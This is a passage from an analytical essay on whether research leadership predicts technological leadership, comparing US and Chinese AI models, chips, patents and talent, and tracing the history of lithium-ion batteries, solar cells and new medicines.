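To express a lag in months, evaluators give the same tasks to every model, work out an overall score for each, and look up when the best American model first reached the score that the Chinese model has now. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a scale on which

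ratio of the odds of success = 10^(difference in score / 400)

If the leading model solves a task three times in four, its odds are 3 to 1. A model 400 points lower has odds of 0.3 to 1, so it solves the task about 23 percent of the time.

In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. The gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, a newer American model, was much smaller on some tests than on others.

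| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest | 98.6 percent | 100 percent |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 percent | 95.5 percent |
| Fixing faults in real software | 75.3 percent | 81.0 percent |
| Rewriting programs in another language (unpublished test) | 41.7 percent | 78.0 percent |
| Turning software flaws into working attacks | 21.4 percent | 40.7 percent |

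Percentage gaps between US and Chinese models can mislead, because easy tests hide the difference when both models get nearly everything right. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October. Either figure could reflect a small or a large difference in ability, depending on the tests.

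Published tests can also overstate a model's ability, because the questions or close copies of them may be in its training data. Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between two Claude models that Anthropic, an American company, released in the spring of 2026. But CAISI, using its own unpublished programming test, found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than an older Claude model from February. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post based on 17 tests, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

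The gap also depends on the date. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. It scored 55 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only one American model, which scored 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models because American companies had released stronger ones (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured its lag at 93 days, compared with 177 days for Amazon's open-weight model Ergo.

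The United States leads in these comparisons, which measure performance. China does better on how widely companies can use its models. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American companies were widely adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. China also has more strong developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and dozens of capable Chinese ones.

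### What papers leave out

Companies make a language model by running thousands of chips for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. The companies with the most chips can do the largest runs and test more ideas before each run. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch had identified, and China about 15 percent. The list covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, so the true shares could be quite different. But the supply of new chips is even more uneven, since Huawei's output is far below Nvidia's.

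Money is just as uneven. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Stanford's index. In the previous year's edition, the figures were $109 billion for America and $9 billion for China, or about twelve to one. This comparison exaggerates the American advantage because it leaves out government money. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading Chinese developers run heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. Still, Z.ai built GLM-5.2 after a year with only $105 million in revenue.

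Chinese companies have come close to the frontier with far less computation. Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations went into training some of the models in its index.

| Model | Released | Operations in training | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
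| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 but came half a year later and used roughly one eighty-sixth of the computation. Epoch AI calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but even a tenfold error would leave a large difference. So computing power helps explain who reaches a given level first, but explains much less about who reaches it six months later. Chinese training runs have probably grown since then. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which makes it one of the largest open-weight models ever released.

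Data and engineering are harder to measure. Companies pay specialists to write and grade answers, and learn from what millions of users ask. Engineers also have to keep tens of thousands of chips working together when some fail every day. As in chipmaking, companies publish little of this work in journals.

American companies have also stopped publishing much of their research. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. In 2025 Google DeepMind reportedly began delaying papers on generative AI by six months. Chinese developers more often release a detailed paper with their models, and DeepSeek published its work on the R1 reasoning model in *Nature*.

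American companies publish a smaller share of their research than Chinese companies do, which pushes paper counts in China's favour. Suppose each country's companies produce 100 important results a year, and American companies publish 30 while Chinese companies publish 60. Anyone counting papers would find China ahead by two to one, although the companies had done the same amount of research. Universities write most AI papers, so the distortion in ASPI's totals is smaller than in this example. It will be largest in research on frontier models, which bears most directly on who has the strongest AI.

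### The transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers, a design that eight researchers at Google published in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier networks read a sentence one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer compares every word with all the others at once. The network gives each pair of words a score, and turns the scores s for a given word into weights:

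weight of word i = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

If three words score 2, 1 and 0, the network gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and mixes their information in those proportions. The comparisons do not depend on one another, so many chips can do them at the same time. A company could therefore make a model much better by buying more chips.

Google used the transformer to improve translation and search, but OpenAI, then a small non-profit, was the first to build very large models with it. Its first GPT model had 117 million parameters in 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google spent the next few years catching up. Google's researchers had trained their largest 2017 model in three and a half days on eight chips, while training GPT-4 took about 900,000 times as much computation.

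A research breakthrough, then, did not guarantee that a company would lead. By 2023 all eight researchers had left Google, several to found start-ups. In 2024 Google brought one of them back in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

Google and OpenAI are both in the San Francisco area, so the United States kept the lead even though Google lost it for a time. That fits Martin's estimate that American inventors keep nearly 70 percent of the commercial value of American science. Several American companies had the money, chips and engineers to use the idea, so it did not matter much to the country which of them did. A country with only one such company would have been more exposed to that company's mistakes.

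Chinese companies had the same access to the transformer paper, but that was not enough for them to keep up at first. Z.ai released its first GLM model only in March 2021, and Chinese rivals to ChatGPT came out after ChatGPT. Publication did help Chinese companies in the longer run, since their leading models are also transformers.

The transformer drew on work from abroad, in particular a 2014 method from researchers in Montreal that let a translation program focus on the relevant words of a sentence. Six of the transformer paper's eight authors were born outside the United States.

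### AI patents

China passed the United States in yearly AI patents around 2020, according to *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026). To identify AI patents, the researchers trained a language model on patents that US patent office staff had labelled by hand, then ran it on 7.7 million American and 5.4 million Chinese patents. On a labelled test sample, 97 percent of the patents the model classified as AI were correctly classified, and it found 91 percent of the AI patents in the sample. The patent office's own program scored 40.5 and 37.5 percent on the same measures.

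Researchers used citations and vocabulary to check whether a program trained on American patents also worked on Chinese ones. The Chinese patents it picked out cited American AI patents in fields such as machine learning several times as intensively as other Chinese patents did, and used technical language similar to that of the American patents.

In 2023 the Chinese patent office granted 183,302 AI patents and the US office granted 48,197. But AI made up 20.5 percent of all patents in China and 21.2 percent in the United States, so China's lead in AI patents is proportionally no larger than its lead in patents overall. The AI category is also very broad, and its largest group covers planning, while natural language processing is one of its smallest.

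The patent counts are by patent office, not by nationality, and Samsung, Canon and Sony are among the largest holders of American AI patents. IBM and Microsoft usually hold the most, but neither makes the strongest models, so owning many AI patents is evidently a poor guide to who has the best AI.

Fang and colleagues then asked how far each country's inventors draw on the other's work. For Chinese patents they calculate

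P = (citations to US patents / number of US patents) / (citations to Chinese patents / number of Chinese patents)

If inventors ignored nationality when citing patents, P would be 1. Suppose Chinese AI patents cite American ones 100 times and Chinese ones 400 times, and there are 5 million American and 4 million Chinese patents to cite. That is 20 citations per million American patents and 100 per million Chinese ones, so P is 20/100, or 0.2. Fang and colleagues also calculate the same measure for American patents' citations of Chinese ones.

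Citation between the United States and China has intensified in both directions since 2005, so their AI research has not separated. But Chinese AI patents draw on American work more heavily than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents draw on Chinese work less heavily than other American patents do. The imbalance is largest in algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware. SCCEI describes this as a mostly one-way dependence on the American frontier.

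Some of the imbalance may come from Americans overlooking useful Chinese inventions, as Qiu and colleagues found they do with Chinese chemistry, but that cannot explain why Chinese inventors cite American AI so much. The timing of patents in language technology also suggests that China followed the United States. American patents in the field rose steadily to 7,930 in 2020, while Chinese ones began to grow rapidly only after that year, as large language models were becoming important.

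### Where the researchers trained and where they work

China trains more leading AI researchers than any other country, but the United States employs more of them. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, traced where researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, had studied and worked. In 2022, 47 percent had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, and 18 percent had earned it in the United States. But 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China. Among researchers with the very best papers, 57 percent worked in the United States and 12 percent in China.

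Much of the American lead therefore depended on researchers educated in China. At American institutions, researchers with a first degree from China slightly outnumbered those with one from the United States. The United States gained a lot from these researchers, and a count of its own universities' papers would not explain that gain.

The flow is changing, since only 11 percent of these researchers worked in China in 2019. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution looked up the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time in the United States, and most of those had returned to China. If DeepSeek is typical of Chinese AI companies, China is now keeping the people its universities train, which makes ASPI's forecast more plausible than when they were leaving.

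### Research base or fast following?

Chinese companies are only a short time behind American ones, despite having had much less computation and money. One explanation is that China's large research base produces enough good scientists and new methods to make up the difference. The other is that Chinese companies keep up by using published research and distillation.

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains another model to give similar answers. The method works best when the model being trained is already fairly capable. DeepSeek's researchers used about 800,000 examples from R1 to make much smaller models far better at mathematics. Many companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones without objection. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use.

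China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against US AI distillation allegations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of American models on an industrial scale, and said the Chinese government was aware of it. The House Homeland Security Committee says Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the models' answers, and concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities taken from American models.

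China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It said that distillation is a neutral and common technique, that American companies have distilled many Chinese models, and that Beijing would take countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms. The ministry's point that distillation is common is fair, but it does not address the charge about fraudulent accounts.

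The general improvement in training methods is too slow to account for the short lag. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level halved about every eight months. GPT-5 used about 11 times as much computation as Kimi K2.5, so on that trend it should have taken

log₂(11) × 8 months ≈ 28 months

to match GPT-5 with Kimi's budget. Moonshot came within two points on Epoch's index in under six. The estimate for GPT-5 is rough, and the trend comes from an earlier period, but Chinese companies do seem to have had either unusually good methods or outside help.

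The pattern of Kimi K3's abilities is some evidence that its developer had outside help. British and American government testers found it well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, though ahead of GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, or training on another model's outputs, as a possible reason. A distilled model is likely to be weakest at tasks its developer could not easily ask the original to do, and American companies restrict questions about hacking. Other Chinese models are less lopsided. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking tasks, is six to seven months behind on them, which is about as far behind as Chinese models usually are overall.

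Distilled data is a small share of what a model learns from. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), they would total about 32 billion tokens, or 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for the main training of its V3 model. Distilled answers could still matter a great deal in the final stage of training, when developers teach a model to reason and use tools, but a company has to build a good model before that stage.

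Distillation also can't explain why China in particular is so close. Companies in Europe, Japan and India can read the same papers and buy access to the same American models, but none of those places has several companies within a few months of the frontier. Even Amazon released a weaker open-weight model than Moonshot did, despite having far more money and chips. China's advantage over other followers is most likely its large supply of well-trained AI researchers, along with a big home market and investors willing to accept losses.

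China's research base probably explains why it, rather than another country, is close behind the United States, and learning from American models probably helps explain how it stays so close with so little computing power. That learning alone would not put China ahead, because it requires a better model to learn from.

The crackdown on distillation should help show how much Chinese companies have relied on answers from American models. If they relied heavily, their lag should grow as American companies get better at blocking distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. But that forecast also reflects export controls and the immaturity of Chinese chips, so a wider gap would not by itself show that Chinese companies had relied on distillation.

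### Does AI support the forecast?

Whether AI supports the forecast depends on which research field is used. The United States led natural language processing in ASPI's counts until the latest edition, and American companies went on to build the strongest language models. But China already led machine learning in ASPI's first index, for 2018 to 2022, and four years after that period ended, it still does not have the strongest models. Both fields are relevant to language models, so a forecaster would have to choose between them in advance.

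AI is clearer evidence against using research leadership as a proxy for present strength. China leads in papers and patents, while the United States leads in models, computing power and investment. A different measure of research matches the lead in models better. Lockhart and colleagues found that the United States leads in prescient AI research, which combines ideas in surprising ways that other scientists soon take up. The transformer should score highly on such a measure.

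It is too early to tell whether leading in AI research predicts having the strongest AI later, but the evidence so far is slightly against it. China's share of influential AI research has risen for years, but its models were about eight months behind in April 2026 and six in June, close to the seven-month average since 2023. The best sign of a narrowing gap is Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days, though that is a single model on a different measure. If research were helping China catch up, the lag should be shrinking steadily, unless the chip shortage is cancelling the effect.

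The answer should come sooner in AI than in most technologies. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer paper, while extreme ultraviolet lithography took more than two decades to reach a factory. If China's recent lead in language research matters as much as ASPI supposes, a Chinese model should top the independent rankings for a sustained period by about 2031. If China still leads in papers then but its models are still half a year behind, the forecast will have failed in AI, unless chip controls are clearly to blame.

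## Did the research leaders keep the lead in batteries, solar power and medicines?

Scientists in the United States, Europe and Japan did the foundational research on lithium-ion batteries and solar cells, but China now makes more than 80 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries and an even larger share of its solar cells. In medicines, the United States still leads in both research and output, though China is catching up quickly. Batteries and solar panels sell mainly on price, and companies learn to cut costs by making them in large numbers. A new medicine sells because it works, and patents keep competitors from copying it for years. Research leadership should therefore be a better predictor of technological leadership in medicines, though the evidence for this is mixed.

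### From the oil crisis to the camcorder

A lithium-ion battery works by moving lithium ions back and forth between two electrodes, the cathode and the anode. In the 1970s Stanley Whittingham, a British chemist at the American oil company Exxon, made a cathode from titanium disulphide, which has gaps that lithium ions can slip into. His battery gave just over two volts, but its anode contained metallic lithium, which made the battery liable to explode. John Goodenough, an American physicist then at Oxford, predicted that a metal oxide would give a higher voltage than a sulphide, and in 1980 he got as much as four volts from cobalt oxide. Akira Yoshino of the Japanese chemical company Asahi Kasei replaced the metallic lithium with petroleum coke, a form of carbon. His 1985 battery was the first commercially viable one, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in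 Chemistry 2019* (2019). Sony put lithium-ion batteries on the market in 1991.

The science came from several countries. *A retrospective on lithium-ion batteries* notes that Walter Rüdorff saw titanium disulphide take up lithium in 1965, eight years before Whittingham used it in a battery. *Brief History of Early Lithium-Battery Development* lists a 1978 French patent by Michel Armand and a colleague. Someone forecasting from this research in 1980 would probably have expected the industry to settle in the United States or Britain.

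Japan took the lead in lithium-ion batteries because it had the customers. Much of the early research was a response to the oil crisis of 1973–1974 and aimed to run cars on batteries, according to the International Energy Agency's commentary *The rise of lithium-ion batteries* (2026). But early batteries were far too expensive for cars. Makers of portable electronics could afford them, and the leading ones were Japanese. *Battery Geopolitics* (McBride, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the example of camcorders, which were expensive enough to absorb the cost of the battery.

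South Korea overtook Japan in a similar way. Korean companies developed the flat batteries that smartphones needed, and in 2011 Samsung passed Panasonic as the world's largest producer.

### How China took over

China had little of the relevant expertise in 2010, when Japanese and Korean companies still led the industry. But its government had decided in the early 2000s that electric cars could help the country enter a car market run by foreign companies and import less oil. According to the IEA, the government created demand through a 2009 programme that put electric vehicles into public fleets and, from 2013, subsidies for private buyers. Sales rose from under 20,000 in 2013 to over 300,000 in 2016. From 2015 to 2019, only cars with batteries from approved suppliers qualified for the subsidies, and every approved supplier was Chinese.

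By 2016 China had 217 battery makers. The government then removed the protection, cut the subsidies and let the companies compete, and most of them lost. The two largest Chinese producers now make more than half of the world's batteries.

The IEA thinks that this large, predictable demand may have mattered more than any other form of support. One country's history can't prove that, because China was also supplying cheap land and capital and securing minerals. But a comparison with Europe and the United States gives the idea some support. They had the scientists and the car companies, but far fewer buyers of electric cars for most of the 2010s.

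### A battery from Texas

Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) is stronger evidence that the benefits of research can go to places other than where it is done. Goodenough's laboratory at the University of Texas discovered this cathode material in the mid-1990s. It is cheap because it contains no cobalt or nickel, and it rarely catches fire, but it stores less energy for its weight and conducts electricity poorly. The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, which worked with the Texas group through Armand, helped solve the conduction problem by coating the particles with carbon.

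LFP batteries made up over 55 percent of the electric vehicle battery capacity sold worldwide in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). Chinese factories make almost all of the LFP cathode material.

The United States tried to build an LFP battery industry. A123 Systems, a Massachusetts company founded in 2001 on research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sold LFP batteries, and in 2009 the Obama administration awarded it hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Autoblog's *How the U.S. let EV battery tech born here wind up* (2023). Few Americans were buying electric cars, and A123 went bankrupt in 2012. Wanxiang, a Chinese maker of car parts, bought it. In 2023 Ford announced a $3.5 billion LFP factory in Michigan that would use technology from CATL, China's largest battery maker. According to Autoblog, an American company could have been supplying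 the technology to a Chinese one instead.

Patents are part of the explanation. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but only in the countries that granted it. The University of Texas licensed its LFP patents to Hydro-Québec, which spent years in court against A123 and others. In 2011 Hydro-Québec and its partners set up a Swiss company to sell licences, and A123 settled, according to EnergyTrend. AI Online (2011) reported that Sony already had its own licence.

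The patent owners agreed not to charge Chinese companies a fee as long as they used LFP only in China, according to the IEA's *Global Supply Chains of EV Batteries* (2022). Companies elsewhere faced fees and lawsuits. The agreement was valuable mainly because China had the world's fastest-growing fleet of electric cars. By the time the patents expired in 2022, Chinese companies had about ten years of practice making LFP batteries.

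Patents were probably not the main barrier for everyone else, though. The European Patent Office revoked the main LFP patent in December 2008, but Europe still did not build an LFP industry. Windpower Engineering's *U.S. tech firm wins appeal in European Patent Office* describes the challenge to the patent. Other patents, such as those on the carbon coating, may have discouraged some companies. Most Western and Korean carmakers also preferred nickel-based batteries for their longer range.

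The expiry of the LFP patents in 2022 provides another test of whether patents were holding European companies back. *LFP patents expired* (2025), an analysis by the British law firm Shoosmiths, calls the technology freely accessible but says that barriers to commercial use remain. In 2025 nearly all the LFP batteries in the European Union's electric cars still came from China. If patents had been holding European companies back, some would have been producing the batteries by then, or at least been close to it.

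Chinese companies also improved LFP batteries themselves. BYD, a maker of cars and batteries, removed the modules that normally hold the cells inside a battery pack, so the cells filled more of the space. CATL's version raised the energy density of an LFP pack to about 85 percent of that of a common nickel-based pack, which made LFP practical for ordinary cars. These improvements came from company engineering and would have been hard to predict from a count of highly cited papers.

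China's lead in batteries lets it restrict other countries' access to the technology. In October 2025 it announced export controls on LFP components and the machinery and know-how to make them, then suspended the controls for a year. The controls could have prevented the United States, where LFP was discovered, from buying what it needed to produce the material.

### What practice is worth

Economists describe the effect of experience on cost with a simple formula:

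c = c₁ × Q^(−b)

Here c₁ is the cost of the first unit, Q is the number of units made so far, and b measures how fast the cost per unit falls. Each time Q doubles, the cost per unit falls by the same proportion, 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 20 percent, a company that has made 16 times as many batteries as its rival has had four more doublings, so its cost per battery is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of its rival's.

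The IEA reports that yearly demand for batteries in 2025 was almost 1,000 times its level in 2000 and that the price of cells had fallen by 97 percent. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, so prices fell by roughly 30 percent each time demand doubled. This estimate is crude because it uses yearly demand, while the formula uses the total number of batteries ever made. The decline began before 2000. *A non-academic perspective on the future of lithium-based batteries* puts the price at about $5,000 per kilowatt-hour in 1991 and $101 in 2021.

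A learning rate does not show that practice caused the fall in prices, because cheaper batteries also attract more buyers and so raise output. Nor does the curve separate out the effect of research, which continued throughout. Micah Ziegler, Juhyun Song and Jessika Trancik of MIT tried to separate the causes in 2021. They attributed most of the fall in costs between the late 1990s and the early 2010s to research and development, mainly in chemistry and materials, and put economies of scale second. This is the best evidence that research affects the price of batteries. But research lowers prices for everyone who can use the results, so it does little to predict which country will have the factories.

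New factories show more directly what practice is worth. If a factory spends C on each cell it makes and throws away a share s of them, then

cost per good cell = C / (1 − s)

Chinese factories have average yields well above 90 percent, according to the IEA's *Global battery markets are growing strongly* (2026). If each cell costs C to make, a good cell costs 1.11 × C at 10 percent scrap. McBride reports that new operations scrap roughly 40 to 90 percent of what they make. A good cell costs 1.67 × C at 40 percent scrap, about 50 percent more than at 10 percent scrap, and 10 × C at 90 percent. Factories can recover some of the materials, so the real extra cost is smaller, but a company without patient investors may not survive it.

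Learning is also slow, and the IEA says most factories need more than five years to get close to their planned output. Companies based in North America owned over 35 percent of the battery capacity in the United States in 2025, not counting joint ventures with Asian producers, yet they made only about 3 percent of the batteries in electric cars sold that year. Even experienced Asian companies take longer to do this in Europe and the United States, where they have fewer specialised workers and fewer equipment makers nearby to help when something goes wrong. LG Energy Solution of South Korea would have lost about $650 million in 2024 without American tax credits.

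McBride puts the cost gap between European cells and cheaper Chinese imports at 10 to 27 percent for nickel-based batteries and 24 to 50 percent for LFP, and gives efficient production as the most important cause. Cheap materials do not explain the gap, because European makers save only a little by importing Chinese cathode and anode materials. In slides on the electric car market, the IEA (2026) attributes the faster fall in Chinese prices to both economies of scale and better battery technology.

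Dry coating, a new way of making batteries, could make some of this experience obsolete. It presses powder directly onto metal foil, which would remove three of the seven main production steps and cut manufacturing costs by up to 30 percent. Tesla says its process works commercially, but companies in China are developing the method too, and factories will not scrap their older equipment soon.

### Solar power

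Three scientists at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. It turned about 6 percent of sunlight into electricity. The cells were so expensive that for years their main use was on satellites.

As with batteries, the solar industry grew where governments created buyers. Japan began a long research programme after the first oil crisis, and in 1994 it started to subsidise solar panels on homes. Japanese companies, led by Sharp, made about half of the world's solar cells in the early 2000s. Germany then became the largest market. From 2000 a German law guaranteed a high price for 20 years to anyone who produced solar power. In 2007 the German company Q-Cells passed Sharp as the largest cell maker.

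German buyers did not mind where their panels came from, and Chinese companies soon supplied many of them. One of the first was Suntech. Its founder, Shi Zhengrong, had earned his doctorate at the University of New South Wales in Sydney under Martin Green, whose group held the record for the efficiency of silicon cells for much of the time since the 1980s. Shi returned to China in 2001 and opened a factory in Wuxi with money from the city. Two other members of Green's group, Zhao Jianhua and Wang Aihua, helped to found China Sunergy in Nanjing. They brought tacit knowledge that papers leave out. China became the largest producer of solar cells around 2008, and Q-Cells went bankrupt in 2012. Suntech went bankrupt a year later, but other Chinese companies took its place.

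In 2023 China made about 98 percent of the world's silicon wafers, 92 percent of its solar cells and 85 percent of its finished panels. China's share of panels has probably fallen since then, because India and the United States have used tariffs and subsidies to attract panel factories. But many of those factories still import cells or wafers.

Australia did the research but kept almost none of the solar industry. Green's group developed the cell design used in most of the world's panels around 2020, and a German institute, Fraunhofer ISE, introduced the design that has since replaced it. Chinese factories made nearly all the cells of both designs. Australia had sunshine and excellent scientists, but no large home market at the time and no electronics industry to build on. In *America Is Losing the Innovation Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), the former MIT president Rafael Reif makes the same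 complaint about the United States, listing solar panels and LFP batteries among the technologies that Americans invented and China now makes.

Trancik, Goksin Kavlak and James McNerney found that research was the largest cause of the fall in solar panel costs between 1980 and 2012. After 2001, when Chinese factories began to grow, economies of scale became almost as important.

### Did China's papers or its products come first?

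China probably led the production of solar cells before it led research on them. By ASPI's count, China led research in at most four technologies in 2003–2007, and solar cells are unlikely to have been one of them. In 2008 China was the largest producer. No Chinese company held the efficiency record for silicon cells until LONGi took it in 2022. A forecaster who relied on papers would have missed China's rise in solar power.

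Chinese companies became the largest battery cell producers only towards the end of the 2010s, and China probably led in battery research before then. In ASPI's first index, for 2018 to 2022, China had about 65 percent of the high-impact papers on batteries and the United States about 12 percent, and a lead that large takes years to build. Chinese patenting also grew before the end of the decade. According to KnowMade's *Chinese players are crowding LMFP patent landscape*, most applications for LFP and a related material came from companies and institutes outside China until 2010, and Chinese applications began a steady rise around 2012.

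This is one of the better examples of research leadership predicting technological leadership, but it is weak evidence that the research caused the technological lead. The government's support for electric cars began in 2009 and would have encouraged both factories and laboratories. Battery makers were also hiring thousands of engineers, which gave universities a reason to train more of them and to do research on batteries.

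Japan's industry survived the country's decline in research. The Strategist reports that Japan now ranks among the top five countries for research in only three of the 74 technologies ASPI tracks, compared with ten a decade ago. Yet Panasonic supplied over 40 percent of the battery capacity in American-made electric cars in 2025, and its battery business was profitable.

The next generation of batteries should offer a cleaner test, because the research record already exists but most of the factories have yet to be built. *The geostrategic race for leadership in future electric vehicle battery technologies* (Hemmelder, Tietze and colleagues, 2025) covers 32,572 patent families in six such technologies. China had the most patents in all six, but the lead in patent quality varied. McBride finds the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea well placed in patents on silicon anodes and lithium-metal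 batteries, but in danger of falling behind in sodium-ion batteries, which need no lithium.

China has nearly all of the existing and announced sodium-ion factories, but its research and its manufacturing experience would both predict that, so sodium-ion can't show which one decides who leads. Silicon anodes are a better test. If research decides, Western, Korean and Japanese companies should hold a good share of that market in the early 2030s. But existing battery factories can use silicon anodes, and most of those factories are Chinese, so China could well take the market anyway.

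### Medicines

The United States has led in biomedical research since the Second World War, and its papers in the field are more likely to become highly cited than those from China, the European Union, Japan or India, according to NCSES. Foreign Affairs reports that funding from the US National Institutes of Health contributed to nearly every drug that American regulators approved between 2010 and 2019.

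American output is also the largest, followed by China's. The National Science Board puts the world's value added in pharmaceuticals at $966 billion in 2024 and the American share at 28 percent, or about $270 billion. Value added is an awkward measure for medicines because it depends on prices, which are much higher in the United States than elsewhere. An Indian factory that makes billions of cheap pills adds little to the total. The measure also depends on where drug companies book their profits, and they prefer countries with low taxes.

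China's development of new drugs has grown quickly. In 2025 Bloomberg News counted more than 1,250 Chinese drug candidates that had entered development in 2024, up from about 160 in 2015. The United States had about 1,440 in 2024. China also registered more clinical trials than the United States that year, roughly 7,100 to 6,000, according to the data company GlobalData. According to Foreign Affairs in April 2026, the Chinese industry had nearly caught up in the pace at which it brings new drugs to market.

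Counts of candidates have the same weakness as counts of papers, since a slight variation on an existing drug counts as much as a new kind of treatment. Purchases by Western companies are better evidence because they risk their own money. According to DealForma, which tracks such agreements, Chinese companies supplied nearly a third of the drugs that large pharmaceutical companies licensed in 2024 for at least $50 million up front, up from none five years earlier. In 2025 Pfizer paid $1.25 billion up front for rights to a cancer drug from the Chinese company 3SBio.

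The best-known example is ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug from Akeso, a company in southern China. It blocks two proteins, one that shields tumours from the immune system and one that helps them grow blood vessels. Scientists in Japan and the United States had identified both targets, and drugs against each already existed. The Chinese contribution was to combine these known ideas well and test them quickly. In a 2024 trial with 398 Chinese patients, ivonescimab kept the cancer in check for a median of 11.1 months, compared with 5.8 for Keytruda, the American drug that is the world's best-selling cancer treatment. In a later international trial with a different group of lung cancer patients, ivonescimab also delayed the disease, but the gain in survival narrowly missed statistical significance.

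Paper counts don't clearly forecast this. China took the lead in genetic engineering only in the latest edition of ASPI's count. Drug discovery takes several years, so work on the Chinese candidates of 2024 must have started when American research was further ahead than it is now. Reforms at the Chinese drug regulator from 2015 onwards, which shortened the wait to begin a trial, probably did more to produce these candidates, along with cheap and rapid recruitment of patients.

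Licensing also splits the income from a drug between countries. Summit Therapeutics, an American company, bought the rights to ivonescimab in North America, Europe and Japan in 2022 for $500 million up front, up to $4.5 billion in later payments, and royalties. If annual sales there reached $10 billion and the royalty were 12 percent, $1.2 billion a year would go to China, and Summit would keep the rest for its costs and profit. China can therefore become a leading inventor of medicines well before it earns as much from them as the United States does.

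### A vaccine from several countries

National totals can be a poor guide to a single product, as the messenger-RNA (mRNA) vaccines against COVID-19 show. These vaccines carry instructions that cells use to make a harmless piece of the virus, which trains the immune system. In 2005 Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian-born biochemist, and Drew Weissman, both at the University of Pennsylvania, showed how to alter mRNA so that the body would not attack it. The mRNA also needed fatty particles to carry it into cells, and much of that technology came from Vancouver, Canada.

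The American company Moderna and the German company BioNTech, which had hired Karikó in 2013, were the first to use this research. BioNTech worked with Pfizer, which ran the large trials and sold the vaccine in most of the world. Britain was the first country to authorise their vaccine, in December 2020, and factories in Belgium, Germany and the United States made most of the doses.

The United States made the key discovery behind mRNA vaccines and had one of the two successful companies, the other company's main partner and the largest market, which fits its high retention rate. But Germany produced a much smaller share of the world's biomedical research and still had a company ready to use the discovery at the same time. China, the second-largest producer of research, did not approve its own mRNA vaccine until 2023 and never offered BioNTech's to the general public on the mainland, so its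 research output did not give people there a better vaccine in 2021.

American policy has since turned against mRNA technology, and Foreign Affairs reports that researchers can now get almost no federal money to develop mRNA vaccines. If research leadership matters in medicine, the United States should start to lose ground in mRNA products during the 2030s, even though it still has the companies and the customers.

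### Why medicines might be different

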